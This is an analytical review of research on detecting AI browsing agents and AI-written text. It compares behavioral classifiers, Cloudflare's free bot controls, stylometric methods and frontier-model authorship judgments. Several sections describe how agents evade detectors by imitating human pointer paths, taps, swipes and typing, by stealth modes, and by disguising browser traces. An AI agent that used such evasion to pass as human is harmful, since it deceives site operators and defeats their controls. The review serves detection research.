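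*Whose Agent Are You?* seems to contradict part of this. On its pages with an email field, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT each moved the pointer more than 150 pixels and typed text one character at a time, pressing roughly 40 to 70 keys per session. The pointer results may still be compatible, because the study measured total path length, and jumps between click points also count toward that length. The keyboard results are harder to reconcile, at least for ChatGPT, which only ever pasted text in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

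Differences in the software probably explain this. *Whose Agent Are You?* ran Claude through Anthropic's general computer-use tool instead of the Chrome extension, and ran ChatGPT's agent with the model GPT-6.1 Sol. Skyvern changed in the opposite direction and pressed almost no keys. A profile seems to apply to one version of an agent run in one way, so agents with the same brand name can have different profiles.

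### Accuracy and observation time

The behavioral classifier scored an F1 of 0.9994, which corresponds to roughly one error in a test set of about 1,500 visits. The classifier based on browser fingerprints scored 0.82, and the one that used both kinds of evidence made no errors.

That result is weaker evidence than it seems of how the classifier would perform on new people. Wang and colleagues don't mention keeping each student's records together when they split the data into training and test sets. Each student contributed about nine records, so the classifier had probably trained on other visits by most of the people in the test set. It may have learned how these particular students type and scroll, as well as how people in general do.

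*Whose Agent Are You?* avoids this problem. Its 30 participants each went through the site once, and the researchers tested the classifier on visits held back from training. Behavior alone again gave a perfect F1 for six agents and the human class. However, even with no errors among 30 people, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 10%.

The features in that study also included which pages a visitor opened. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last exercise in every one of their 30 runs, which the researchers attribute to these agents planning a list of pages in advance. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked a button that appears when the pointer hovers over a panel. These differences in behavior are real, but they depend on the exercises, and few shops or forums have anything similar.

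Identifying agents by their behavior also takes time. Wang and colleagues repeated their test using only the first 5 seconds of each visit, then the first 10, and so on up to three minutes. Accuracy stopped improving after about three minutes with behavior alone, and after about one minute when the classifier also had the browser fingerprint. The agents typically finished a task within three minutes, so a site that relied on behavior alone would often be able to classify them most accurately only after they had booked the flight or posted the reply.

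Technical evidence is available sooner than behavioral evidence. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) combined details of the network connection, the request headers and the browser. They report distinguishing all six agents they tested from one another and from people without observing any behavior. However, all the human visits came from the researchers' own two computers, which makes them unusually easy to recognize as human. *Whose Agent Are You?* found the two kinds of evidence complementary. Connection and header details did better in the first few requests, and behavior caught up as the session went on.

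### A task left out of training

In the tests described so far, the classifier had already seen every task. A website that buys or builds a detector may want to use it on pages that were not part of its training data. To simulate this, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on two of their tasks and tested them on the third:

| Task left out of training | F1, behavior only | F1, behavior and browser fingerprint |
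|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The behavioral score fell by as much as 0.37. Many of the features depend on the task as well as the visitor. A flight form has more fields than a shop's search page, so every visitor produces more input and change events there. Claude typed only on the forum, so a classifier trained on the other two tasks would have only examples of Claude without key presses. Skyvern types only the last 20 characters, which also looks different in a long reply than in a form full of short entries.

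Adding the browser fingerprint restored most of the lost accuracy, because a fingerprint stays the same whatever the visitor is doing. The gain would probably be smaller on a public website. Each local agent ran on the same few computers in training and testing, and each student did all three tasks on a personal machine, so the classifier could succeed partly by recognizing computers from its training data. On the open web, Browser Use would run on thousands of computers that the site had never seen, and some of their owners would also visit the site in person.

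The paper reports only averages over the eight classes for this experiment, so it is unknown how many students the classifier misclassified as agents on an unfamiliar task. Although the task was new, the test was still closed-world because all seven agents were in the training data.

A site could reduce the problem by collecting training data on its own pages, but it would need fresh data after any substantial redesign and after updates to the agents.

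### People who do not behave like the students

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that undergraduates are a narrow sample of internet users, but argue that the sample is good enough for their only aim, which was to find out whether humans and agents can be told apart. This is reasonable for the average difference in typing speed, but less convincing for the pointer, because some people never use one.

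Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, compared how eight sighted people, eight blind people and an AI agent in two configurations carried out the same 30 computer tasks. Pointing and clicking made up 58% of the sighted participants' actions. The blind participants, who used screen readers, worked entirely with the keyboard. A detector that treats a lack of pointer movement as a sign of a machine could label such users as agents on every visit, even if its average error rate is low.

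A paste event was the most useful feature for telling the eight classes apart in a short assignment, but it would be poor evidence of an AI agent on a login page. People paste addresses, passwords and text they have drafted elsewhere, and password managers can fill in a login form without any key presses.

Visitors' behavior over longer stretches may be a fairer signal. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues grouped individual actions into methods, such as searching or editing, and methods into goals. Blind and sighted participants looked more alike at these higher levels. The agents also looked more like people in their methods, but they made fewer corrections, asked for help less and recovered from fewer mistakes than people did.

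A detector based on such differences would not penalize someone for navigating with the Tab key. The evidence is still preliminary because there were few participants. The labels for the methods also came from a language model, which agreed with a human annotator on about 80% of actions. The detector would have little evidence to use when a person does a familiar task without mistakes.

### Cloudflare's free controls

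Wang and colleagues compared their classifier with the bot blocking offered by Cloudflare, which provides hosting and security services to more than a fifth of all websites. They turned on two free controls, one that blocks particular AI crawlers and one that blocks AI bots in general, and had the seven agents repeat their tasks. Only Manus failed, while the other six completed everything. The researchers report that their own classifier detected all seven.

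The one success, with Manus, probably came from the agent identifying itself rather than from its behavior, since Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. Cloudflare also blocked some requests under the names ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User, but these came from the companies' servers, and the agents on the test computers kept working. Blocking requests from ChatGPT-User did not stop ChatGPT Agent either.

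The comparison favors the research classifier, which had trained on these seven agents doing these three tasks on this website. Cloudflare's controls have to work on millions of sites without turning away customers, and they largely target crawlers that collect text. Still, the test shows that the free controls available in early 2026 mostly failed to keep out AI browsing agents.

Fayolle and colleagues got a similar result with a partly different set of agents. They used the general block on AI bots together with Bot Fight Mode, a free feature that gives suspicious visitors a computing puzzle. Of 16 combinations of agent, model and settings, 13 got through. So did cURL and wget, two simple download programs whose names appear in every request.

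The researchers concluded from their logs that Bot Fight Mode was acting only on traffic from known data centers, while their own visits came from university addresses with a good reputation. Two of the three blocked combinations used Browser Use in its "stealth" mode, which runs on the company's own cloud servers. Cloudflare had blacklisted those servers' addresses, so the mode made the agent easier to detect, although it was meant to hide it. An agent on a home computer is harder to block this way because it uses its owner's ordinary address.

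Neither experiment measured Cloudflare's paid products. Wang and colleagues describe commercial systems from Cloudflare, HUMAN and DataDome that combine rules, challenges, decoys and machine learning. Any of these might have caught agents that the free controls missed. However, according to Fayolle and colleagues, the paid versions of Bot Fight Mode offer more controls but use the same detection technology as the free version.

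Results can differ even between free products from one company. In the same study, Cloudflare's Bot Fight Mode and its block on AI bots let ChatGPT Agent through, but Turnstile, its replacement for CAPTCHA puzzles, stopped it. Turnstile kept the page in endless verification, without ever refusing the agent, until the agent gave up or tried another way in.

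## What movement detectors pick up and how imitation affects them

A detector can recognize an AI browsing agent by traces of the language model or of the tool that turns the model's commands into clicks and key presses. The model's traces come from the time it takes to decide on each step and its own way of going through a site. A detector that relies on the tool's traces will probably mistake a plain script that uses the same tool for an AI agent, and it may miss an agent that uses a different one.

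Choudhary and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich and the company Kontext, expected the model's pauses to distinguish agents from humans and designed four of their features to capture those pauses.

### Four detectors without a label for agents

Their agent was Claude, which controlled Chrome through Playwright in 1,025 sessions. Its ten tasks included searching Google, following Wikipedia links, logging in, dragging and dropping, and filling in a multi-step form. The human data came from CaptchaSolve30k, a public collection of more than 14,000 recordings of people solving CAPTCHA puzzles with a mouse.

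Real bot traffic with reliable labels is hard to get, so the researchers simulated the bots. They drew each bot's feature values from statistical distributions, with different settings for three types: bots with no mouse or keyboard activity, simple scripted bots, and bots that partly resemble people.

They trained four detectors on human and bot sessions only, then tested them on the agent sessions. In the table, the bot score is the average probability that a detector assigned to "bot", and the cut-off was 0.5.

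| Detector | Agents labeled human | Average bot score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% | 0.633 |
| SAINT, a transformer network for tables of data | 34.5% | 0.633 |
| Random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote | 30.0% | 0.548 |
| XGBoost, a form of gradient-boosted trees | 0% | 0.904 |

The researchers attribute the misses to the missing label rather than to weak models. But XGBoost had the same two labels and missed nothing, which doesn't fit that explanation well. They call its success coincidental and brittle because it depended on signals such as missing scroll events and missing pointer movement before clicks. Their final detector depends on much the same absences, however, and it is hard to see why these would be robust there if they are brittle in XGBoost.

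When the researchers added agents as a third class, the models no longer missed any. The researchers tried three types of model, with ten random splits of the data for each, and in all 30 runs the model recognized every one of the about 154 agent sessions in the test set.

This step gave the detectors both a label for agents and examples of them. According to a footnote in the paper, a two-label detector trained with agents marked as bots "would of course classify them as bots", so the examples were probably enough to stop agents from passing as human. The third label lets a site treat agents and bots differently, for instance by admitting a shopping agent and blocking a scraper.

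The 39.1% also depends on the simulated bots. A two-class detector learns its boundary from both classes, so other simulated bots would have moved that boundary and changed the share of agents classified as human. The paper nevertheless counts the figure among the results that do not depend on the simulated bots, because the humans and agents were real.

### How few features were enough

The detector used 17 numerical features, and each takes a website some effort to measure. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on every set of up to five features, 9,401 in all, to find the smallest set that caught every agent. They also started with all 17 features and dropped one at a time.

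| Features | Agent recall | Agent precision | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightness of the pointer's path | 100% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Pointer events per second, and share of clicks just after a pointer jump | 100% | 0.994 | 0.926 |
| Pointer events per second, and spread of click durations | 100% | 1.000 | 0.904 |

The first row is the classifier that labeled everything an agent. Either of the two feature pairs identified agents properly. Telling humans from bots was harder than identifying agents, and took five features to reach a macro-F1 of 0.991. Neither pair relies on a single decisive feature. Pointer events per second alone caught only 70% of undisguised agents, and removing the pointer-jump feature from the full set of 17 left recall at 100%.

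The researchers designed the jump feature to detect agents whose pointer leaps to a button right before a click. Once they defined it strictly, it was zero in all 1,025 agent sessions and around 0.05 for humans, so the classifier was using the absence of such jumps as a sign of an agent.

The count of two features may be too low. According to the paper, seven yes-or-no features stayed in every combination, including whether a session contained any keyboard events. If so, the smallest working detector had nine features, and some of the seven reveal which task the session came from, because nobody types while solving a mouse puzzle. However, the paper also describes training the path-straightness classifier on a single column, which suggests that the seven features were not always included.

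### Five levels of imitation

The researchers then tested how well detection worked when the agent's movements and timing looked more human. They defined five levels, the first with no imitation and each later one more demanding for the detector. The detector caught all 2,299 sessions, with 1,025, 150, 300, 300 and 524 at the respective levels.

The paper also reports 22,990 predictions without a miss and a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate that starts at 99.984%. Those predictions come from only 2,299 sessions, each classified ten times. The 1,025 undisguised sessions also supplied the agent examples in the training data, which leaves 1,274 sessions with some imitation. Zero misses in 1,274 sessions is still a strong result for this agent, but it is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.24%, some 15 times the maximum the paper's interval allows.

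Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the stream of mouse events, which the imitation left unchanged. A physical mouse produces a dense stream of pointer and wheel events, and Playwright does not, whatever path the pointer takes. They write that the detector is "better understood as identifying automation pipelines than as identifying agent cognition".

The results of the search that removed features one by one fit this explanation. Measures of the path's shape were among the first it removed, and macro-F1 rose from 0.987 to 0.996 after the first eight removals. Within ten steps, the search had removed all four features meant to capture the model's pauses, and the detector still missed no agents.

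However, that kind of search only shows which features a detector can do without. If the tool's traces already identify every agent, any other feature will look unnecessary, even if it might be informative by itself. The experiment therefore shows that this detector did not need signs of reasoning, but not whether such signs were present.

### One model, one tool and different tasks

Every agent session used the same model and the same tool, so the data cannot separate their effects. A clearer design would run several models through the same tool, one model through several tools, and ordinary scripts through each tool.

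Ordinary scripts matter most for the third label, AI agent. If the detector picks up Playwright itself, it should also label a simple Playwright script as an AI agent. The simulated bots can't be used to test this because their clicks averaged 50 ms, while undisguised Playwright clicks in the study lasted less than 2 ms. A real Playwright script would therefore look more like the agents than like the simulated bots. Two of Xu and Li's four classifiers mistook some real scripts for AI agents.

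Claude showed different profiles in the tests by Wang and colleagues and in *Whose Agent Are You?*, which is indirect evidence that the tool matters. The Munich team expects the traces it found to appear with other tools that control the browser the way Playwright does, but calls this an untested prediction. It also expects its detector to miss agents that control the browser some other way.

The tasks are the other weak point, because people in the CAPTCHA data never typed or scrolled. A classifier could therefore score well by labeling every session with typing as an agent's. To check for this, the researchers repeated the test with only nine features that both kinds of session contain, such as click duration and the rate of pointer events. Agent F1 stayed at 1.000, and the macro-F1 fell by about 0.01.

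This rules out the crudest version of the problem, but a feature can exist in both tasks and still depend on the task. Someone solving a mouse puzzle moves the pointer almost all the time, while someone reading Wikipedia may not touch it for a minute. They would differ widely in pointer events per second, the one feature that both successful pairs contain.

The recordings also differ. The puzzle data lists the pointer's position at fixed intervals, by default 240 times a second, and the researchers converted these lists into events, whereas the agent data consists of events produced by the browser itself. This conversion may account for some of the difference in event counts. The scroll-speed feature is a more obvious case, since it is zero for the humans and missing for the undisguised agents. The nine-feature test did not include it, so it cannot explain the whole result, but it shows how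 easily a detector could separate the classes by the source of the recordings instead of by behavior.

Everyone in the puzzle data also used a pointer, so the study did not test the detector on people who navigate by keyboard. Recording people on the same ten tasks with the same logging script would settle most of these doubts, and the researchers recommend collecting human data on matched tasks.

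### Phone agents that imitate touch

On a phone, taps and swipes replace clicks and pointer paths. *Turing Test on Screen*, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Carnegie Mellon University, compares people and agents in 21 apps for social media, shopping, video, trip planning, office work and learning. The human participants included young, middle-aged and elderly people. The agents included UI-TARS, AutoGLM, AgentCPM, and Mobile-Agent-E with two language models.

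The researchers expect agents to need imitation. Apps that depend on advertising revenue have reason to block agents that skip the ads, and the paper describes how WeChat and other large platforms restricted accounts after the Doubao Mobile Assistant tried to automate tasks across apps.

The agents were easy to recognize when they didn't imitate people. Their taps took almost no time and their swipes were straight, while people's taps lasted 0.05 to 0.10 seconds and their swipes curved. UI-TARS typically waited 5 to 10 seconds between actions, and Mobile-Agent-E waited 50 to 80 seconds.

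The benchmark measures how often a detector correctly tells an agent from a person, so guessing would score about 50%. This table gives each detector's range across the five groups of apps, first without imitation and then with the form of imitation that worked best against it. The detectors in the last two rows use 24 features of each swipe. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap.

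| What the detector examines | Without imitation | Lowest with imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of taps | 98–100% | 61% |
| Time between actions | 80–92% | 50–53% |
| Best single feature of a swipe | 99.7–100% | 72–93% |
| All swipe features, support vector machine | 98–99% | 87.5–93% |
| All swipe features, XGBoost | 99.5–100% | 94.5–99% |

Simple checks on one feature thus lost most of their value, while classifiers that combined features lost much less. An imitation can match people on each feature and still get the relations between features wrong. Even the lowest figure for a trained classifier may be good enough in practice, because a session contains many swipes. A detector that classifies 87.5% of single swipes correctly would be right about 98% of the time with a majority vote over five swipes, if its errors were independent. They probably aren't quite, since one agent tends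 to repeat the same kind of swipe.

Disguising the time between an agent's actions could also make its swipes easier to detect. In the only setting that disguised this timing during real tasks, a single feature was enough to detect the swipes with about 99.9% accuracy in every group of apps.

In that setting, the agents' rate of completed tasks also fell from 75% to 15% in trip planning and from 57.5% to about 29% in office and learning apps, but it rose from 61% to 75% in video apps. Imitating people should not make an agent better at finding a video, so changes of that size may be partly chance. The much larger drop in trip planning is less likely to be chance. According to the abstract, agents can become hard to tell from people "without sacrificing performance", which is true for some of the settings but not for this one.

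These results are more mixed than the Munich study's on whether detectors pick up the tool or the model. The software that delivers the taps causes the near-zero tap durations. The long gaps between actions come from the language model, which needs time to process each screen, and those gaps alone identified agents with 80% to 92% accuracy. The figures are partly out of date because Mobile-Agent-E ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, and an agent with a faster model would leave shorter gaps.

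The end point of a swipe was another clue that persisted after imitation. Agents aim for the center of a button or other element more exactly than people do. In the social media apps, the accuracy of a check on the vertical end point rose from 62% to 73% after imitation in live use. The researchers expect detectors to move from single gestures to longer stretches of behavior and to look for signs of curiosity, distraction and indecision, but they did not test such a detector.

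### Imitated typing and AgentShield

Research on forged typing began well before AI agents. Serwadda and Phoha (2013), in *Examining a Large Keystroke Biometrics Dataset for Statistical-Attack Openings*, objected that tests of keystroke verification assumed human impostors who did not try to imitate anyone. Using typing data from more than 3,000 people, they attacked three verification systems with computer-generated typing. The systems' average equal error rates rose by 28.6% to 84.4%. Increases of that size would raise a 10% error rate to about 13% to 18%. The attack was more effective with shorter strings. These systems verified particular people, whereas an AI agent on a public website usually only has to pass as human.

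*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentShield, a detector from the same year that uses changing web forms. The forms reveal how much a visitor moves the pointer, how long they hold down each key and how quickly they react to a new field. AgentShield flagged all 139 form sessions by agents in their default state, across eight setups, and none of the 11 human sessions. But six of AgentShield's own authors produced those human sessions. Even if they were typical users, a sample this small is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 24%.

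AgentShield's developers also tested agents instructed to act like people. Such an instruction reaches the language model but may not change the tool that carries out its actions. For instance, when Wang and colleagues told Claude to type, it held each key for only about 1 ms.

In a stress test published in November 2026, Nilforushan and colleagues found that agents could still be detected when only their browser traces or only their behavior was disguised. When both were disguised, the agents passed all the checks tested, although the timing between their actions remained a clue. That timing depends at least partly on how long the model takes to decide, a kind of evidence the Munich detector could work without. It may not stay useful for long, because faster models pause less, and in the phone benchmark a check on the time between actions fell to little better than guessing.

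## Telling chatbot text from human text

Imitating human typing doesn't change the text an agent posts, so a site can examine the text itself. It can compare the text's word frequencies with those of known texts, measure how well a language model predicts the text, or use a classifier trained on labeled examples. In 2026 it also became practical to ask a general-purpose language model whether a chatbot wrote the text.

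### Burrows's Delta

In 2002, John Burrows introduced Delta, the most influential word-frequency measure. It relies on very common words, mostly function words. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025), writers choose these words largely unconsciously, which makes their rates hard to manipulate.

To calculate Delta, an analyst lists the most frequent words in a collection of texts and finds each word's rate in every text. The next step is to standardize each rate *f*, using the word's mean μ and standard deviation σ across the collection: z = (f − μ) / σ. Delta is the mean absolute difference between the standardized rates of two texts:

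Δ(a, b) = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(a) − zᵢ(b)|

In this invented example with three words, the standardized rates are in parentheses:

| Invented data | the | and | not | Delta from disputed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean in the collection | 5.0% | 3.0% | 0.8% | |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| Disputed text | 6.0% (+1.0) | 3.5% (+1.0) | 0.6% (−1.0) | |
| Chatbot sample | 6.4% (+1.4) | 3.1% (+0.2) | 0.5% (−1.5) | 0.57 |
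| Human sample | 4.3% (−0.7) | 3.2% (+0.4) | 0.9% (+0.5) | 1.27 |

For the chatbot sample, the differences are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, which average 0.57, so the disputed text is closer to the chatbot. Standardizing keeps the most common words from dominating. The chatbot's rate for "not" is only 0.1 percentage points from the disputed text's, and its rate for "the" is 0.4 points away, but "not" adds more to Delta because its rate varies less across the collection. Mikros cites Evert and colleagues, who found that the success of Delta-like measures depends mainly on a different kind of scaling called vector normalization, which brings each text's whole list of numbers to the same overall size. Evert and colleagues proposed that the overall pattern across many words distinguishes an author, rather than a few extreme values.

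O'Sullivan (2025), in *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing*, applied Delta, using the 100 most frequent words, to short stories about someone who falls in love with an artificial human. Crowd workers wrote 250 of the stories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 80, and Llama 3 wrote 50. Each model's stories formed a tight cluster, while the human stories were spread widely. A few GPT-3.5 stories landed among the human ones.

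Part of the difference in spread would be expected even if chatbots wrote exactly like people, because each model counts as one writer with many stories, while the human group mixes the styles of many writers. A fairer test of whether models are unusually uniform would compare them with individuals who had each written dozens of stories. The separation between the clusters is more informative, although O'Sullivan presents it in diagrams, without an error rate.

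The stories were also short for this method. The instructions asked for 150 to 500 words, so many of the 100 words would occur once or not at all in a given story. Eder (2017), in *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution*, found that 2,000 words may be enough in many cases but that some authors need much longer samples. That estimate is for telling individual authors apart, which usually takes more text than separating two broad classes.

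However, chatbot text may not form a single class. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes a consensus that there is no one AI language. ChatGPT and Gemini each have a default style, much as people do, and either can write as someone else when told to. A profile built from one chatbot's text may therefore fail to detect text from another, or from the same chatbot under different instructions.

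### Prediction loss

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a text measures how badly it predicted the tokens that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Suppose a model trained on author A assigns probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.10 to the three tokens of a very short text, and a model trained on author B assigns them 0.10, 0.25 and 0.10. With natural logarithms, the losses are 1.54 and 2.00, so the text fits author A better. Many detectors use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here the perplexities are 4.6 and 7.4, so the first model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 4.6 equally likely tokens.

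In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025), Stropkay, Chen and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested this idea on eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on 643,041 tokens of each author's work, holding out one book per author. They stopped training every model at the same loss, so that no model would have lower loss on the held-out books just because it was better at English. In all ten repetitions, every held-out book had its lowest loss under its own author's model, an accuracy of 100%.

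The researchers also applied the method to the fifteenth Oz book, which was first published under L. Frank Baum's name but which scholars now credit to Ruth Plumly Thompson. The model trained on Thompson predicted the text better than the one trained on Baum. Shared subject matter can't easily explain this, since both models were trained on Oz books. The models also correctly attributed a non-Oz book by each author.

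To find out what the models had learned, Stropkay and colleagues trained new ones on altered texts. With function words blanked out, the models reliably recognized six of the eight authors. They recognized five from function words alone and three from parts of speech alone. Style therefore seems to be spread across vocabulary and grammar, and a measure like Delta discards some of the evidence by concentrating on function words. However, using all the words also lets subject matter influence the result.

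This experiment involved whole books, eight candidates and no AI-written text. Few forum users have published 643,041 tokens. A chatbot can easily produce that many, but detecting chatbot text doesn't require training a new model. Chatbots tend to choose tokens to which a language model assigns high probability, so their text usually has a low loss under the model that wrote it or a similar one. Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, point out that methods based on loss ideally need the source model's output probabilities. Without them, a detector has to use another, often weaker, model.

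Low loss is a poor sign of AI authorship if the text comes from a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time, but a diffusion model starts with a masked text and fills it in over several passes. In *Can You Detect the Difference?*, Tarım and Onan (2025) compared the diffusion model LLaDA with the left-to-right model LLaMA on 2,000 samples. LLaDA's text was close to human text in perplexity and in how much its predictability varied, so detectors designed for left-to-right models missed much of it. Detectors can also make the opposite error and mistake a person's simple, predictable prose for AI text.

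### Classifiers trained on labeled text

A classifier learns which combination of features separates chatbot text from human text by training on many texts labeled "human" or "AI", so nobody has to specify the differences in advance. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* gives accuracies between 81% and 98% for recent classifiers that use stylometric features.

Przystalski and colleagues tested such classifiers on texts of about ten sentences, or roughly 200 words. The human texts were the openings of 2,424 Wikipedia articles. Six language models described the same subjects, once in response to a plain request and once in the style of a Wikipedia page. The researchers kept all texts on one subject together in either the training data or the test data, so a classifier could not succeed by recognizing the subject.

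The first classifiers were single decision trees that used 195 features, such as verb tenses, types of pronoun and variety of vocabulary. The table gives each tree's accuracy at telling one model's text from Wikipedia text. Guessing would score 50%. The Wikipedia texts averaged 243 tokens.

| Model | Average tokens | Accuracy, plain request | Accuracy, Wikipedia style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 223 | 82% | 82% |
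| GPT-4 | 218 | 87% | 84% |
| Llama 3 | 249 | 83% | 80% |
| Falcon | 152 | 93% | 90% |
| Llama 2 | 152 | 96% | 95% |
| Orca | 144 | 96% | 95% |

The three models that wrote the shortest texts were the easiest to detect, possibly because of length rather than style. One of the most important features was the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer and words repeat, so the decision trees could have used it as a measure of length.

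The best result came from a stronger classifier, made of many small decision trees and trained on the frequencies of words and grammatical patterns. It distinguished GPT-4 text from Wikipedia text with up to 98% accuracy. The texts were similar in length, so length can't explain the result. The classifier relied on words that the models overused and on the models' more standardized grammar.

The researchers also had to keep the classifier from relying on traces of their data preparation. They removed punctuation features after finding that these mostly reflected how the Wikipedia texts had been cleaned, and they removed 83 features that involved stray spaces. The movement detector trained on CAPTCHA recordings had a similar problem, since its human and agent data came from different sources.

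Przystalski and colleagues claim success only for "a well-defined text type", which is appropriate because they used one encyclopedia and models from 2024 or earlier. Other research they cite found that trained detectors usually work on larger or smaller versions of a familiar model but do less well on a new model family. Adding even a few examples from the new family to the training data can largely fix this. Detectors therefore need regular updates, as profiles of browsing agents do.

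A simple classifier came third in a 2024 detection contest and beat all the organizers' neural baselines. It used TF-IDF weights, the scheme Ali adapted for chatbots, and did well mainly because attempts to disguise the texts affected it less.

### Asking a general-purpose model

In May 2026, someone accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine as naive. The author was later cleared. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that just a few months later, frontier models could answer *Granta*'s question from a single text.

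Each model received a single document and a plain prompt, with no examples, reference texts, tools or web access. It had to list its observations with quotations, weigh them, and estimate what share of the text came from AI, from 0 to 1. An estimate of 0.5 or more counted as "AI". Other experiments in the paper were about identifying the lab or person behind a text.

The documents came from 24 public datasets of student essays, peer reviews, news, fiction, web pages and academic writing. The researchers ran ten models on the full collection, and the results include 36,427 of its documents. To track progress over time, they also ran 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026, on a sample of 860 documents.

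On the full collection, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English, and Pangram flagged none. Allowing for chance, the true false-positive rates on similar documents would be below about 0.05% for Carbon and 0.03% for Pangram. The browsing-agent studies each tested between 11 and 56 people, too few to set limits nearly this tight.

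The improvement since 2024 has been rapid. Each of the 860 documents in the sample has two labels, one for who wrote the prose and one for who had the ideas, so random guessing would get both right about 25% of the time.

| Model | Released | Prose right | Ideas right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 55% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 75% | 80% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 94% | 97% | 91% |

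GPT-4o was barely better than guessing, which explains why earlier researchers dismissed the approach. The best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, got both labels right 63% of the time. Across 61 models, accuracy correlated strongly with general ability (r = 0.94).

Because the datasets are public, the models may have been trained on some of the documents, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did almost as well on 200 stories newer than their training data. Dates in a text could also show that it was older than chatbots, and Opus 5.5 used that argument in 9.5% of its explanations for human texts. But changing every year in 190 documents to 2026 changed no more verdicts from the three leading models tested than rerunning the same prompt did.

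### How far the false-positive rate applies

The 0.01% figure covers only English. Desai and colleagues excluded 2,002 human documents, including all those in other languages, because machine translation or an added AI summary might have made the label "human" wrong. The accuracies they report with and without these documents suggest that Carbon flagged roughly 2% of them and GPT-6.1 Sol roughly 5%. Some of those flags may have been correct, but a forum with users who write in Polish or Hindi can't assume an error rate of 0.01%.

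Recent news was harder too. The researchers took 1,000 articles published in the US on 10 and 11 November 2026, of which Pangram labeled 812 human and 188 AI. The models' agreement with Pangram varied:

| Model | Share of Pangram's "AI" articles flagged | Share of Pangram's "human" articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 95% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 78% | 0.5% |
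| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75% | 20.6% |

Nobody knows for certain who wrote these articles, so when a model disagrees with Pangram, either could be wrong. The test also treats Pangram as the standard, so it can't reveal Pangram's errors. Bradley Emi, a co-author of the paper, works for Pangram Labs, which gave the project free credits. These ties are a reason to repeat the test independently, although the main finding, that general-purpose models now match Pangram, hardly favors the company. The models can also be cheaper than Pangram, which cost $376 per 1,000 documents at standard prices, compared with $27 for Sol.

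### Ideas, prose and polished text

Desai and colleagues define a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, including its claims, events and organization, and its prose as the wording. A person might put a chatbot's plot into their own words, or write a report and have a chatbot rewrite it. A single label of "human" or "AI" would hide the fact that the ideas and prose came from different sources. The table shows how often each detector correctly identified who wrote the prose.

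| Ideas and prose | Documents | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Pangram 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both human | 11,689 | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| AI ideas, human prose | 50 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Both AI | 16,149 | 97.3% | 98.6% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| Human ideas, AI prose | 8,539 | 81.3% | 82.4% | 83.3% | Not scored |

The last row includes human writing that a model rewrote or polished. This was by far the hardest case, and ProseLens, a detector from some of the same researchers, classified only 46% of it correctly.

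Part of the difficulty is how to define AI-written text. The study counts any text that has passed through a language model as AI-written, however light the edit. In one dataset, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. If a model changed 20 words in a student's 1,000-word essay, most people would still say the student wrote it. A detector that correctly estimated AI's share at 2% would also label the essay human, and the study would count that as an error.

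Pangram defines AI-assisted text differently, applying the label only when the amount of editing passes a threshold, so the researchers didn't score it on this row. Carbon's accuracy of 81% therefore doesn't mean that it missed AI writing a teacher or moderator would care about in 19% of these documents. Before using such a detector, a school or website has to decide how much editing it objects to.

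The models were better at recognizing that the ideas in these documents were human, and Carbon did so 98% of the time. The wording of the prompt mattered a lot. In a development test, Sol recognized the human ideas in 64% of such documents when the researchers asked only a bare question, and in 97% when they added definitions and asked for structured reasoning about both ideas and prose.

Evidence on the reverse case, AI ideas in human prose, is much weaker because it comes from only 50 short stories. Fable 5.2 recognized the AI ideas in 98% of them, Opus 5.5 in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. The study's averages weight all four cases equally, so these 50 stories determine a quarter of each model's score.

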